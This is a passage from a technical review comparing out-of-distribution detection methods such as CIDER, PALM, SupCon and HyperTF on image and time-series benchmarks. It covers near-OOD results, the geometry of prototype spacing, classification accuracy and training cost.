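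Lu and colleagues ran a second near-OOD test for CIFAR-100 with four other sets of unknown images. The average FPR95 was 78.27% for SupCon with KNN, 77.88% for CIDER and 64.40% for PALM. More than half of PALM's 13.5-point lead over CIDER came from a set of resized ImageNet pictures, of which PALM accepted 27.02% and CIDER accepted 56.89%. PALM accepted 66.19% of another set of ImageNet pictures. If resizing left traces in the pixels of the easier set, PALM may have detected those traces instead of the unfamiliar objects.

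The hardest set was CIFAR-10, whose photographs have the same size and style as those in CIFAR-100. At the 95% threshold, PALM accepted 87.25% of them, more than CIDER (84.87%) and SupCon (84.12%). Maximum softmax probability accepted 88.06% but had a higher AUROC than PALM (76.30% against 72.28%).

CIDER's large early gain on the same task depends on a weak baseline. In an early draft, Ming and colleagues reported an AUROC of 77.02% for CIDER and 62.83% for a network trained with cross-entropy, using the Mahalanobis score for both. That score works poorly on cross-entropy features, although using the same score for both networks is normally good practice. An ordinary classifier reaches 76.30% with maximum softmax probability, which reduces CIDER's gain from 14 points to 0.7. The draft also reported a 1.4-point gain over SupCon, but in the PALM paper CIDER was 0.4 points behind SupCon with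 the Mahalanobis score and 2.6 points behind with KNN.

### Why distance between classes helps less with close unknowns

A small calculation shows how spreading the prototypes could help with distant unknowns and do nothing for close ones. Suppose an unknown image shares features equally with $k$ known classes, so that its embedding points along the sum of their prototypes. If every pair of prototypes has the cosine $a$, the sum has squared length $k + k(k-1)a$, and its inner product with each prototype is $1+(k-1)a$. The cosine between the unknown image and each of the $k$ prototypes is therefore

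$$\cos\phi = \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)a}{k}}$$

The table compares this angle at the average prototype separations that Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, which were 75.5 degrees for SupCon and 87.5 degrees for CIDER.

| Classes the unknown image resembles | Angle with SupCon | Angle with CIDER | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2 | 37.8° | 43.8° | 6.0° |
| 5 | 50.7° | 61.0° | 10.3° |
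| 10 | 55.2° | 68.1° | 12.9° |

Wider spacing between prototypes most improves the detection of images that weakly resemble many classes. It doesn't help detect an image that resembles only one class, because the image moves along with that class's prototype. This would happen with a wolf if the network had been trained on dogs but no other similar animal.

Real embeddings also have a component outside the space spanned by the prototypes. The angle between a wolf's embedding and the dog prototype then depends on the size of that component, but still not on the distance between dogs and trucks. Detecting the wolf depends on features that distinguish wolves from dogs, which training for tight classes may discard. This could explain why CIDER does worse than an ordinary classifier on near-OOD images.

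Maximum softmax probability gives a low score to an image that resembles two known classes about equally, even when its embedding lies close to both, because the probability is divided between them. This helps most when an unknown class falls between similar known ones, as often happens with the closely related classes of CIFAR-100. It does not help when the classifier confidently assigns an unknown image to a known class, such as labeling a wolf as a dog.

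The separability gains measured on CIFAR-10 only partly fit this account. The gains for SVHN, iSUN and LSUN exceed anything in the table, so training must also change which features the unknown images share with the known classes. The result for Textures does not fit at all, since its images look nothing like the CIFAR-10 classes but gained even less than the CIFAR-100 images.

### Pre-trained networks

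Changing the loss seems to matter less when a network already has good features. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and got an average FPR95 of 37.47% for CIDER and 37.85% for SupCon with KNN. CIDER was 7.3 points better on Textures and 7.0 points worse on iNaturalist, and the two losses differed by less than two points on the scene images.

This comparison is useful because both losses served as baselines for PALM. The result is less favourable to CIDER than the CIDER paper's own experiment with a ResNet-34, where CIDER beat SupCon on all four unknown datasets. A pre-trained ResNet-50 may leave less room for improvement, or the earlier result may have depended on the choice of classes.

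Results for CIDER in this setting differ between papers by more than the gains under discussion. Zou and colleagues, who also fine-tuned a ResNet-50, obtained 32.10% for CIDER. Lu and colleagues' result for CIDER was 5.4 points worse, and even their 33.17% for PALM was worse. The two experiments may have used different classes or scores, so we cannot rank CIDER and PALM from these results.

When both methods use the same score, PALM has a large advantage over SupCon only on CIFAR-100, where it cuts FPR95 with KNN from 60.22% to 30.23%. With the Mahalanobis score, PALM is 0.4 points worse than SupCon on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points worse on the ImageNet classes. SupCon performs worst on CIFAR-100, so a new loss has the most room to improve there, but most developers of these methods also tune their settings on that dataset.

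### Time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests CIDER on time series instead of images. Its own method, HyperTF, uses one encoder for the signal and another for the signal's frequency spectrum. It compares the unit-length embeddings from both encoders with one shared set of class prototypes.

HyperTF's main loss is a prototype loss with the same form as CIDER's compactness loss, but gradient descent adjusts the prototypes and no dispersion loss pushes them apart. A second loss, $1 - z_t^\top z_f$, draws together a signal's two embeddings, $z_t$ from the signal itself and $z_f$ from its spectrum. A version that uses additional unlabelled signals also trains on a contrastive loss for them.

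The experiments below use the UCR archive, whose datasets each have one measured variable. Known and unknown signals come from different datasets. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 in per cent. Far-OOD results are averaged over the paper's six groups, which include audio, heart recordings and human activity. F1 measures how well the network classifies the known classes.

| Training and score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | F1 |
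|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, maximum softmax probability | 54.45 / 66.99 | 50.0 / 68.3 | 78.99 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 91.90 / 15.83 | 91.5 / 13.6 | 78.99 |
| SupCon, KNN | 93.14 / 14.45 | 96.2 / 9.0 | 67.49 |
| SupCon, Mahalanobis++ | 93.83 / 12.93 | 96.6 / 7.2 | 67.49 |
| CIDER | 92.78 / 15.38 | 95.7 / 10.2 | 78.88 |
| HyperTF | 93.94 / 12.91 | 97.8 / 5.4 | 82.53 |

CIDER had a higher FPR95 than SupCon with KNN on near-OOD signals and in all six far-OOD groups. Most of the differences were around one point, and the largest was 3.4 points, on audio. As in the ImageNet comparison, both methods were baselines, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either. CIDER's 13-point lead over SupCon on CIFAR-100 does not carry over to these signals.

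However, CIDER's classification F1 was more than 11 points higher than SupCon's and almost the same as cross-entropy's. A system that has to name known signals as well as reject unknown ones might reasonably accept a slightly worse FPR95 for better classification.

HyperTF detected unknown signals better than CIDER in every group, even though its prototypes are learned and it has no dispersion loss. So a prototype method can do well without the two features that Ming and colleagues found helpful on images. This doesn't show that those features are harmful, because HyperTF also has a second encoder and uses the frequency spectrum. On near-OOD signals, HyperTF's AUROC was only 0.1 points higher than SupCon's.

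Maximum softmax probability had the highest AUROC of the compared detectors when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 images were the unknowns, but it was close to chance on time series. A simple classifier score that works well on near-OOD photographs is therefore not a safe default for other data.

### Classification accuracy and training cost

On images, CIDER and PALM do not sacrifice classification accuracy for better detection. CIDER classified 94.58% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 94.53% for SupCon and 94.21% for cross-entropy. In the early draft, CIDER's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower at α = 0.5, the setting that detected unknown images better, than at α = 0.95 (75.48% compared with 76.05%). Lu and colleagues report that PALM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is better than or competitive with that of the other methods.

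A developer can also add CIDER's two losses to an ordinary classifier's cross-entropy loss. Ming and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 in the early draft. Compared with cross-entropy alone, accuracy fell from 74.59% to 74.35%, while average AUROC rose from 75.27% to 86.30%. The 75.27% was measured with maximum softmax probability, whereas the draft normally uses the Mahalanobis score for networks trained with CIDER. Cross-entropy alone reached 79.53% with the Mahalanobis score, so the added losses probably account for about 6.8 of the 11 points.

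Training time differs far more between cross-entropy and these methods than among the methods. In the CIFAR-100 timings by Lu and colleagues, an epoch took 12.34 seconds with cross-entropy, about 20 with PALM and about 24 with CIDER. The cross-entropy networks trained for 200 epochs and the others for 500, for a total of about 41 minutes with cross-entropy, 2 hours 46 minutes with PALM and 3 hours 17 minutes with CIDER.

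In comparisons with detectors built on cross-entropy networks, the prototype methods get at least four times as much training time. Comparisons with SupCon do not have this problem, because SupCon also trains for 500 epochs and takes about as long per epoch as PALM. An equal test would also train the cross-entropy network for longer, which could either improve its features or collapse them further.
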